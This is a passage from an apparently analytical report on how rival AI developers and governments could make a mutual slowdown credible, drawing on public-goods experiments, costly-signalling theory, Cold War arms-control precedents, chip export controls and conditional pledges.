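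Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested how much the leader's knowledge matters. They paired 192 students at the University of Nottingham with changing partners over 18 rounds. Each student could keep 40 pence or give it up, in which case both members of the pair received the same amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. At 60 pence, a student earned more by giving, whatever the other did. At 30 pence, the pair faced a prisoner's dilemma, because the giver lost 10 pence while the other gained 30.

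In sessions where only the leader knew the amount, total contributions were about 50 percent higher when followers could see the leader's choice before making their own. The increase came largely from the 30-pence rounds, in which 75 percent of leaders gave when followers could see their choice and 15 percent gave when followers could not. Followers copied the leader 81 percent of the time when the leader gave and 92 percent of the time when the leader refused.

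Those leaders were right to give. Giving first pays if it raises the follower's chance of giving by more than 33 percentage points, according to the formula above with the payoffs for the 30-pence rounds (60, 30, 70 and 40). It raised that chance by 73 points.

When both players knew the amount, the effect disappeared. In the 30-pence rounds, followers gave a third of the time if the leader had given and never if the leader had not, so a leader who gave could expect to break even. Total contributions were slightly lower than when the players chose without seeing each other's decisions, though the difference could be due to chance.

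These results suggest that A's example will influence B most if A knows more than B about the danger or the cost of slowing down. But A might weaken that influence by telling B everything it knows. The followers who copied a leader in a 30-pence round did not know whether the amount was 30 or 60 pence, and most would have kept their money if they had known it was 30. Likewise, if A proved that the danger was only moderate, B might decide to let A deal with it.

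Other experiments have found that leaders can help even without special knowledge. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) combined data from experiments in which groups of three or more stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds and everyone knew the returns. On average, people contributed 37.9 percent of their money to the common pot without a leader and 50.7 percent when a randomly chosen leader went first. Adjusted for differences in the experiments' design, the leader's effect was 11 percentage points.

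The results probably differ because of how often the same players met. Potters and colleagues kept changing the pairs, so a follower who took advantage of a leader rarely met that leader again. In lasting groups, a leader who is let down can stop contributing. A and B resemble a lasting group only while both expect to face the same choice again.

Leaders in these experiments contributed more than their followers, at 59.6 percent compared with 47.8 percent. In a typical design, four people start with 100 each, and everyone receives 0.4 for each unit that anyone contributes. At the average rates, followers end up with about 133, leaders with about 122, and members of leaderless groups with about 123. The leader therefore makes the group richer but gets none of the gain. This is worse for a company that competes with its followers, because it also falls behind them.

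Laboratory subjects risk a few pounds and can see exactly what the others have done. Governments have acted first with far more at stake, and their partners could often hide how they responded.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world grew more afraid of the fallout. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing. The timing was convenient, because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. The United States went ahead with its tests, but the announcement put Washington under heavy political pressure (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

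That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, the kind of positioning Beccherle and Tirole's model predicts.

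The halt then lasted almost three years without a treaty. Nobody built the control posts, so each side relied on its own instruments. The negotiators could not agree on inspections. American officials at first wanted 20 a year and later came down to eight or ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union never offered more than about three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

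Neither side was firmly bound. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing after giving notice, and France, which had promised nothing, held its first test in February 1960. Both Kennedy and Khrushchev faced military chiefs who wanted to start again. The Soviet Union did so on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy complained that it had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Real Time 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following spring. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

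The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 led the United States to stop seven months later. But each government could see whether the other was testing, not whether it was preparing to test, and the one that prepared in secret gained several months. A developer that pauses first faces the same risk, because a rival can buy chips, collect data and write code while its training run is officially on hold. The developer can reduce its potential loss by keeping its own run ready to restart.

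The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The three governments agreed to give up the kinds of tests that each could detect from outside the others' territory.

### Biological weapons after 1969

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up, whatever other countries did. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years the country destroyed its whole stockpile but continued research on defences, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

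At first, the move seemed to work. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* notes that President Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that the programme had existed.

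Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their work more carefully. An example can't influence a partner who doesn't believe it, and it was hard for either side to prove that it had stopped because a laboratory that makes germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines.

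But Nixon had not relied on Soviet cooperation. His advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military use, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They worried more that smaller countries would copy the American programme and acquire a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. In the formula's terms, *b* was at least as good as *d*. The renunciation made sense for the United States even though the Soviet Union cheated, but it would have been a disaster for a country whose safety depended on the Soviet response.

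A should therefore define cooperation carefully before estimating *p*. A forecaster in 1970 who gave the Soviet Union a 90 percent chance of signing a treaty would have been right, but would have learned almost nothing about whether it would stop doing what the treaty banned.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, also went first when he halted nuclear testing in 1985. The halt is one of three case studies of unilateral initiatives by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). The United States kept testing because it was developing new weapons that it wanted to test. The Soviet Union extended its halt several times, then resumed testing in February 1987, after nearly 19 months.

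Six years after that halt began, the United States made the first move. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that it would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* describes the United States as acting on its own while challenging the Soviet Union to do something comparable. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, on 5 October. Bush went further on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin, now leading an independent Russia, replied the next day.

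The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. The two countries took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. But they did not agree to any inspections, and NTI says it is hard for outsiders to tell how fully each country kept its word.

Gorbachev answered quickly because he already wanted these cuts. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev made years earlier. Both men also had a new and urgent reason to act, because Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August and the country was breaking up with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics.

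Bush also risked very little. The Soviet Union's military alliance in eastern Europe had dissolved in July, so the country no longer needed short-range weapons to stop an invasion through Germany. If Gorbachev had done nothing, the United States could have stopped before dismantling the warheads.

This makes it hard to say how much difference Bush's move made. Since Gorbachev wanted the cuts, *q* was probably high as well as *p*, and the two governments might eventually have negotiated a treaty anyway. But nuclear treaties took years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December. Acting first probably mattered less for persuading Gorbachev than for getting his response before he left office.

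### Chip controls and the allies who followed

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. American companies produce many of these machines, but chipmakers also need equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States had been trying to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to join, but acted before they agreed. American officials acknowledged that the controls would become less effective if other countries stayed out. US companies would then lose sales, and China would still get much of its equipment. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023.

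The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and the Dutch controls followed in September. Chinese chipmakers had nine to eleven months to stock up, and they kept buying older machines that the rules did not cover. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024.

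Both allies had their own worries about China's armed forces, and the Dutch government had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. They also knew that the United States could apply its rules to foreign machines containing American technology. In October 2023 it did so for some ASML models that the Dutch rules had left out, and a year later the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for them. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with comparable controls, including both allies.

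So the two allies had a reason to follow that had little to do with the American example. If they wrote their own rules, they could at least decide on licences themselves. The United States made the same threat more believable by first imposing losses on its own companies. Those losses also made it harder to argue that the United States was only trying to win business from ASML.

The allies have not followed every American step since, as the Dutch foreign minister's objection to the American export bill showed in 2026.

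### What made partners follow

The table compares the five first moves. In 1958 and 1985 the Soviet Union moved first, so the partner was the United States.

| First move | Could the first mover see the response? | Could it reverse the step? | Did the partner want this anyway? | Pressure on the partner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Tests yes, preparations no | Yes | Divided | World opinion | After 7 months, for nearly 3 years |
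| US biological weapons, 1969 | No | Slowly | No | Little | Signed a treaty, then cheated |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Yes | Yes | No | World opinion | None during the halt |
| US nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Partly | At first | Yes | Little | After 8 days |
| US chip controls, 2022 | Largely | Yes | Partly | Strong | After 9 to 11 months |

The partner's own motive seems to matter most. The Soviet test halts of 1958 and 1985 were similar and about equally easy to check, but Eisenhower was personally interested in ending tests, while the Reagan administration wanted to continue them. A could therefore learn more from B's earlier proposals, as Bush did from Gorbachev's, than from B's reaction to A's proposals. If B has previously asked for a joint delay or drawn up plans for one, A's move gives B an opportunity to do what it already wanted. If B has shown no such interest, A would also have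 to change B's mind, which the experiments suggest it can do mainly by revealing something B doesn't know.

How long A can count on the partner's response depends on how well A can observe it. Observation was not essential in 1991, when both sides were getting rid of weapons they no longer wanted. But when the partner has something to gain by cheating, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, A has little reason to expect cooperation it cannot see. A delayed training run is harder to observe than a halt to nuclear testing but easier than a halt to work in a germ laboratory, because rivals can see releases but not private training.

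A reversible step limits A's loss but gives B less evidence of A's intentions, because a developer that planned to race could also pause briefly. Nixon's destruction of the stockpile was much harder to undo than the Soviet test halts, but it did not convince the Soviet scientists because they could not verify it. Making a step irreversible therefore does little to convince B unless B can verify that A has taken it.

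Pressure worked on allies that depended on American technology and protection. That is no reason to expect it to work on a rival, which may take it as proof that the first mover only wants to stay ahead. A company has less power over its competitors than a government has over its allies, though it may have some influence through shared customers.

Speed matters more for AI than it did in most of these cases. An answer after eleven months was still useful for chip controls because they were meant to last for years. But if A delays a run by six weeks, B has to decide within that time. Sokov and Potter (2018) point out in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Bush and Gorbachev could answer each other in days partly because neither needed a vote in a legislature. A should therefore look for a step that B's managers can match on their own authority.

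## Signals and reassurance that can be believed

When B responds to A's delay with a short delay of its own, B may sincerely want both sides to slow down. It may also be an exploiter that wants A to slow down so that it can get ahead, and is delaying for a week or two to keep A waiting. A can tell which is true only if B does something that an exploiter would be reluctant to copy.

### When a signal is informative

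Suppose winning A's confidence is worth 4 to a sincere partner and 3 to an exploiter. If sending a signal means giving up something worth 2, both will send it, and A learns nothing. If it means giving up 5, neither will send it. If it means giving up 3.5, a sincere partner still gains by sending it but an exploiter would lose, so A can be confident that whoever sends it is sincere. The same is true for any amount between 3 and 4.

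AI could make an exploiter's gain much larger. If a lead of a few months would let the exploiter dominate the market or other countries, A's confidence might be worth 9 to it. It would then pay for any signal that a sincere partner would pay for. A signal costing 6 would even be a bad sign, because only an exploiter would think it worth the money.

This example assumes that a sincere partner and an exploiter lose the same amount by sending the signal. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree can tell employers which applicants are able, even if students learn nothing useful, because able students find it easier to earn one. Similarly, a sincere B might lose only 1, in staff time and leaked secrets, by letting an auditor read its data-centre logs. An exploiter might lose 10, because it would have to give up training in secret. A could then tell the two apart by whether B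 opened its logs, even if A's confidence were worth 9 to the exploiter. A should therefore look for acts by which an exploiter would lose more than a sincere partner, and these need not require a large sacrifice from the sincere partner.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by spending money they will not get back. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do not always follow this logic.

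Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these differences gives four possibilities, so he added instalment costs and reducible costs. His example of an instalment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country, which continues after the sunk cost of building it. His example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but saves lives if the government does go to war.

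Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The last column of the table gives some of their examples.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word spare it the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public commitment to test models |
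| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, at least partly | Investment in models whose workings people can understand |

Most real acts combine several of these costs. A company that builds a test facility incurs a sunk cost for the building and an instalment cost for its staff. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, which Imbrie and his co-authors also counted as an instalment cost. Toner, one of the co-authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time of writing, so the example praised a competitor of OpenAI.

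Other people's responses can also make a statement costly. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* analyses leaders who say they will cooperate with another country. If businesses under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect that cooperation, the statement alone can reveal that a leader is sincere. Something similar could happen if B announced a slowdown and its customers signed contracts based on the new release date. B would then have to answer to those customers if it abandoned the slowdown. If nobody changes their plans after B's announcement, A should wonder whether B's customers believe it.

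### Whether people believe costly signals

In 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z left a disputed territory. Each read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
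|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With three of the mechanisms, people found a low-cost signal no more convincing than a free one. Fearon had suggested this could happen because a half-hearted signal may show that the sender isn't willing to pay for a stronger one. Reducible costs were the exception, perhaps because people could see that X would want its money back. Instalment costs were the least convincing, and even a cost of 10 was not clearly better than a free threat. Quek thinks people may discount costs that the sender has yet to pay.

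These were threats between imaginary countries, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played a game for money. Determined players were more likely to sink costs, but doing so did not make their opponents more likely to back down. B could therefore send an honest and expensive signal that A's managers ignore.

Lang and colleagues studied the people who send costly signals rather than the people who believe them. People who chose to send a signal formed more cooperative groups, but this effect disappeared when the experimenters decided who would send it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a partner should therefore learn less from safety tests the law requires of that partner than from tests the partner chose to run.

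They also found that low-cost signals identified cooperative people better than high-cost signals did, which seems to conflict with Quek's results. Both findings could be right, since a high cost may impress observers but also deter many sincere senders. If A insists on a very costly signal, it may wrongly dismiss partners who would have cooperated.

### Reassurance when both sides are wary

So far only A has had doubts. But B may be just as worried that A will take advantage of it, in which case any gesture is risky for whoever makes it. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that two trustworthy players can still reassure each other if they are willing to take more risks to cooperate than untrustworthy players are.

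Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. Each player knows its own type, sincere or exploiter, but not the other's. A sincere player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only the other cooperates. For an exploiter, these payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone. The first round's payoffs are the second's multiplied by a factor, so its stakes can be smaller or larger.

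The table shows what each player can expect over both rounds if it thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other is sincere. It assumes that both treat a cooperative first step as proof of sincerity.

| Size of the first step, if the main one is 1 | Sincere player cooperates first | Sincere player does not | Exploiter cooperates first | Exploiter does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
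| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

If the first step is small, an exploiter will cooperate too, because it gives up little and can take advantage of the other player later, when more is at stake. If the first step is very large, even a sincere player is afraid to take it. When the first step is 0.75 times the size of the main step, only a sincere player cooperates. If the main step is an eight-week delay, the first would be a six-week delay.

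With these payoffs, if *t* is the chance that the other player is sincere, the first step must be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the size of the main one. (If *t* is one half or more, there is no upper limit.) The range shrinks as *t* falls, from between 0.5 and 1 at 25 percent to between 0.2 and 0.25 at 10 percent, but it never disappears. Kydd concluded that sincere states can always find a way to reassure each other, however little trust they start with.

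This contradicts offensive realism, the view that states can never be sure enough of one another's intentions and so have to assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, mostly students at Purdue University, who played for money. They found that the size of the first step mattered roughly as Kydd predicted. When it was 0.2, fewer than 60 percent of the players who cooperated first were sincere. When it was 2, nearly 85 percent were, but far fewer players cooperated. In the second round, pairs of sincere players cooperated most often when the first step had been of intermediate size.

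Even then, they did so only a little over 40 percent of the time. When players were told the other had a two-thirds chance of being sincere, the best result was 54 percent. When the chance was one-third, 60 to 80 percent of sincere pairs failed to cooperate, even with intermediate first steps. Sincere players often refused to cooperate when cooperating would have earned them more on average, and those who refused were worse at guessing whether the other player was sincere. Managers and officials have more experience than students, but they also have more to lose. B may not respond to a well-chosen first step as readily as the model predicts.

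Kydd's conclusion also requires that the payoff from exploiting the other player not be too large relative to the other payoffs. Suppose exploitation in the second round had a payoff of 9 instead of 2. At 25 percent trust, the first step would have to be at least 2.25 times the size of the main one to deter an exploiter, but a sincere player would not risk a first step larger than the main one, so no first step could distinguish the two.

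### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more patient approach in 1962, called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side says that it wants to reduce tension, announces a small concession in advance, makes it on schedule and invites the other side to respond. It keeps making concessions for a while even if the other side does nothing. It also keeps the ability to defend itself, retaliates in a limited way if the other side tries to take advantage of it, and makes larger concessions if the other side reciprocates.

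Several laboratory experiments tested this approach with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), one programmed opponent stated its general intentions, announced each choice and sometimes retaliated, while another used its announcements to deceive. In a similar experiment, some people received a handwritten note promising cooperation after the tenth round, and others received one offering it only if they cooperated too. The unconditional promise produced the most cooperation, and the conditional offer still produced more than no note.

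These experiments are better evidence that people respond to a conciliatory opponent than that they can recognize one who is only pretending. In Lindskold (1979), *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, for example, the simulated opponent cooperated in all of the last ten rounds. A real exploiter might behave just as well for 20 rounds and then take advantage of the other player.

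Supporters of GRIT often cite the summer of 1963. In June, President Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and said the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet press printed his speech in full. The Soviet Union then dropped its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen, and the United States stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the United Nations. The test ban treaty followed in August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence the Kennedy experiment and thought it supported Osgood's theory. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, so they might have moved closer anyway.

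Yoder and Haynes's results suggest a problem with starting small, since exploiters make small concessions nearly as readily as sincere players do. Repeating small concessions probably adds little evidence of sincerity. Suppose 90 percent of sincere partners and 70 percent of exploiters would make a given small concession. If A begins at 50 percent, one such concession raises its estimate that B is sincere to 56 percent. Five would raise it to 78 percent if each were independent evidence. But an exploiter that makes the first concession to keep A waiting will probably make the next four for the same reason, so A's estimate should stay close to 56 percent until the concessions are large enough to hurt an exploiter.

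In his later work on the end of the Cold War, Kydd gives more weight to large steps. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. A leader who planned to expand westwards would have needed those divisions. The United States had ignored his earlier halt to nuclear testing, which he could reverse at any time, but his withdrawals eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers.

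GRIT may still help keep two sides in contact and show each what the other can deliver. A could start with small concessions for those reasons, but it should not treat B's small concessions in return as strong evidence that B will cooperate when much more is at stake.

### Reassuring a rival about overwhelming power

Reassurance is hardest when one side expects to become so strong that nobody could punish it for breaking its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage gained through AI to destroy or subjugate other countries. Such an advantage would let it get its way against any rival indefinitely. They note that gaining one may not be technically possible, but they ask the question because a rival that feared for its survival might attack before the United States got there.

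One problem with using costly signals to make assurances of future AI safety cooperation believable is the power-shift problem. A country gives an assurance under present conditions but has to keep it after AI has made it far stronger. A fine that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown tenfold.

They show formally that sunk costs cannot solve this problem. Suppose war now would leave each side worse off by 5, and dominating its rival later would be worth 9 to an aggressive United States but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 5 to prevent the war. An aggressive government would accept up to 14, because it would also gain the 9 from dominating its rival later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter a restrained one. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

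Tying hands could work better, because a government would be penalized only if it broke its promise. If the penalty were 10, even an aggressive government would gain nothing by breaking the promise, so its rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But it is hard to see who could impose a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

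The type-shift problem is that the government may change. A restrained president may lose an election or become less restrained as dominance gets closer. Suppose the rival would lose 5 units from war now and 50 from being dominated later. It should hold off attacking only if it thinks the chance of a restrained United States turning aggressive is at most 10 percent. If that risk is 3 percent a year, the assurance is enough to prevent an attack for about three years.

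Policy can also change quickly while the same people remain in charge. On 30 June 2026, the US Commerce Department lifted restrictions on two Anthropic models that it had imposed just weeks earlier. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as part of a pattern of reversals. A foreign official judging how long an American assurance would last might well consider this reversal, even though the restrictions were not promises to another country.

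### Removing the option

A government could avoid both problems by making it impossible to use its advantage aggressively. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask.

Restricting AI models and proving to a rival that they are restricted would both be very difficult. Developers cannot yet make models reliably refuse prohibited requests, and users often find ways around the restrictions. The rival would have to confirm that the systems it knew about were safe and that no others were hidden. A model with no military abilities could still help scientists invent a new weapon or help build a successor that had no restrictions. Developers could try to make each generation of models pass its restrictions on to the next, but then they might be unable to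 correct a mistake in those restrictions.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. They describe the last three in the table as speculative.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives fresh evidence of American intentions | Talk is cheap |
| Respect for sovereignty in the documents that define how models should behave | Makes models less willing to help attack another country | Training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour |
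| Officials with a record of restraint | Suggests restrained intentions | They can leave or change their minds |
| More oversight by Congress of secret weapons programmes, first strikes and covert action | Makes it costlier for a president to act alone | May suggest that new weapons are close |
| Escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets | The United States loses them if it attacks | It might take them back by force |
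| Weapons that work only in defence | Limits its ability to strike first | Either side may try to deceive the sensors |
| Automatic damage to American assets after a first strike | Punishes an attack without needing anyone's approval | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Escrow is a reducible cost. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise not to attack. The chips would not need a set return date, so the United States could not wait to get them back before attacking. But they would have to be worth more than anything it could gain from an attack.

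Automatic punishment has a diplomatic precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any party could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Sanctions returned this way in September 2025. Automatic damage to a country's own weapons or data centres would be far more drastic, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept it today.

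### When partial reassurance is enough

These measures look inadequate if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it aggressively. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it aggressively. Multiplying these gives the rival a 15 percent chance of being dominated. If the rival would attack only when that chance is above 10 percent, the United States needs to lower the rival's estimate of aggressive use from 50 percent to 33 percent. If the rival were certain of the first two, the United States would have to lower that estimate to 10 percent.

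Reassurance may not need to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in five years mainly wants to know that it will be safe until then.

Some Americans would object to making concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be making them for its own benefit, since even a war it won could do it severe harm. They also recognize that once a country can bind itself convincingly, others may pressure it to commit to less reasonable demands. A bigger doubt is whether frightened governments reason this carefully. Many of Yoder and Haynes's players assumed the worst after seeing a cooperative act, even though only a dollar was at stake.

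B's assurances to A can fail in the same ways. While B is behind, it may sincerely intend to follow A's delay, then change its mind once the delay has put it ahead. An arrangement that would still restrain B after it took the lead is therefore more useful to A than evidence of what B wants today.

### What an uncommitted partner could do

B can do a good deal to make itself believable before it signs anything. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking about a signal's "fakeability", meaning how easily B could send it without doing what it is supposed to show. The table ranks eight things B could do, from hardest to easiest to fake. The order is a judgement, and details such as the size of a deposit could change it.

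| What B does | What an exploiter would give up | How it might still fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a third party lock the chips it would need for racing | The means to race | Keep other chips hidden |
| Lets outsiders monitor all its largest training runs | Secrecy | Train somewhere they don't know about |
| Leaves a large deposit that it forfeits if it races | The deposit | Treat it as the price of winning |
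| Delays a run that is ready to start | Weeks of progress | Prepare the next run in the meantime |
| Has its board approve a matching delay and name who can stop a run | Some freedom to act | Have the board reverse the decision |
| Pays for staff and tools that only a joint slowdown would need | A modest sum | Pay it |
| Publishes a precise conditional pledge | Some reputation | Dispute that A met the condition |
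| Praises slower development | Nothing | Say it |

The signals are ranked by how much more they burden an exploiter than a sincere partner. A delay could burden a sincere developer more than monitoring would, but it ranks lower because an exploiter could delay one run while secretly training another model. Monitoring would expose the secret run, so it burdens an exploiter much more than a sincere partner. A delay is harder to fake if B also accepts monitoring.

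A deposit can deter an exploiter only if it is larger than what the exploiter would gain by getting ahead. If that gain is $5 billion, a $100 million deposit will not stop the exploiter, though a $6 billion one might. Few sincere companies could afford a deposit that large, so monitoring will often be more practical.

A board decision is weaker evidence of B's sincerity than a delay is, but better evidence of whether B can act. Once A is fairly sure that B is willing, it would learn more from a board vote than from another display of good intentions.

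A government could similarly let foreign inspectors visit its largest data centres, report how much computing power its companies use, or pass a law that lets it stop a training run. The law would show that the government could act, but an exploiter could pass the same law and never use it. Inspections would be much harder to fake if the inspectors could choose which sites to visit.

A signal's meaning also depends on its context, and can change once people know that others are watching for it. If A announces that it will treat a six-week delay as proof of good faith, B may start calling routine delays safety measures. A should therefore ask whether B's engineers were ready to start the run, and vary the evidence it asks for.

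CSET warns that the transparency a signal requires can conflict with privacy and security, so a sincere B may refuse to admit monitors because it fears that its model weights will leak. CSET also notes that signals sent at the same time can contradict each other. If a Chinese developer offered access while its government announced a race for military AI, an American partner might reasonably give the offer little weight.

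CSET suggests that governments discuss signals with allies and competitors in advance and rehearse them in exercises. A could also tell B which acts it would find convincing, and ask which of them B could perform without harming its own security. If B later refused to perform one of those, the refusal would also be evidence about its intentions. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be sincere or an exploiter, and they choose as a signal a form of monitoring that 90 percent of sincere partners but only 20 percent of exploiters would accept. If B then refuses the monitoring without a good reason, A should lower its estimate that B is sincere from 50 percent to 11 percent.

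## Conditional offers, small steps and the law

A convincing signal from B makes A more confident, but A still has to delay before it knows whether B will, so it risks delaying alone. They can reduce that risk by making pledges that bind neither of them until both have signed, or by starting with steps so small that neither loses much if the other doesn't follow through. Whether a pledge is binding depends partly on the law, and American antitrust law may stop companies from making the most useful pledges.

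### Pledges that take effect together

In an assurance contract, each person agrees to contribute only if enough others also agree. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only once a project reaches its target. Many treaties have a similar rule, called a threshold for entry into force, which sets how many states must ratify the treaty before it binds any of them.

Suppose A, B and a third developer, C, are considering a joint six-week delay. Each gets 10 if all three delay and 2 if all three race. If only two delay, the third overtakes them and gets 12, while they get −4 each. A developer that delays alone gets −6.

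Suppose A delays first and thinks B and C are each 60 percent likely to follow. If they decide independently, there is only a 36 percent chance that both will. A can expect 0.7 from delaying, compared with 2 from racing if the others would race too. Now suppose A instead signs a pledge that binds only when all three have signed. If B or C refuses, A keeps racing and gets 2. At the same odds, A can expect 4.9 from signing.

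The table shows what each of the three can expect from signing or refusing, and how this changes if two signatures are enough to make the pledges binding.

| What the other two do | Sign, if all three must | Refuse, if all three must | Sign, if two are enough | Refuse, if two are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sign | 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| One signs | 2 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| Neither signs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

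When the agreement needs all three signatures, A never does worse by signing than by refusing, however little A trusts the others. Even if signing cost A 0.5 in lawyers' time, it would be worthwhile if A saw more than a 6 percent chance that both others would sign. When two signatures are enough, each of the three does at least as well by refusing, so none has a reason to sign.

Requiring all three signatures prevents C from racing while the others delay, but it also gives C a veto. If C sees little danger in racing, it will refuse, and the agreement won't take effect even though A and B are willing to delay. A and B should therefore require only the signatures of developers whose racing would defeat the purpose of the delay, so they can leave C out if it is two years behind.

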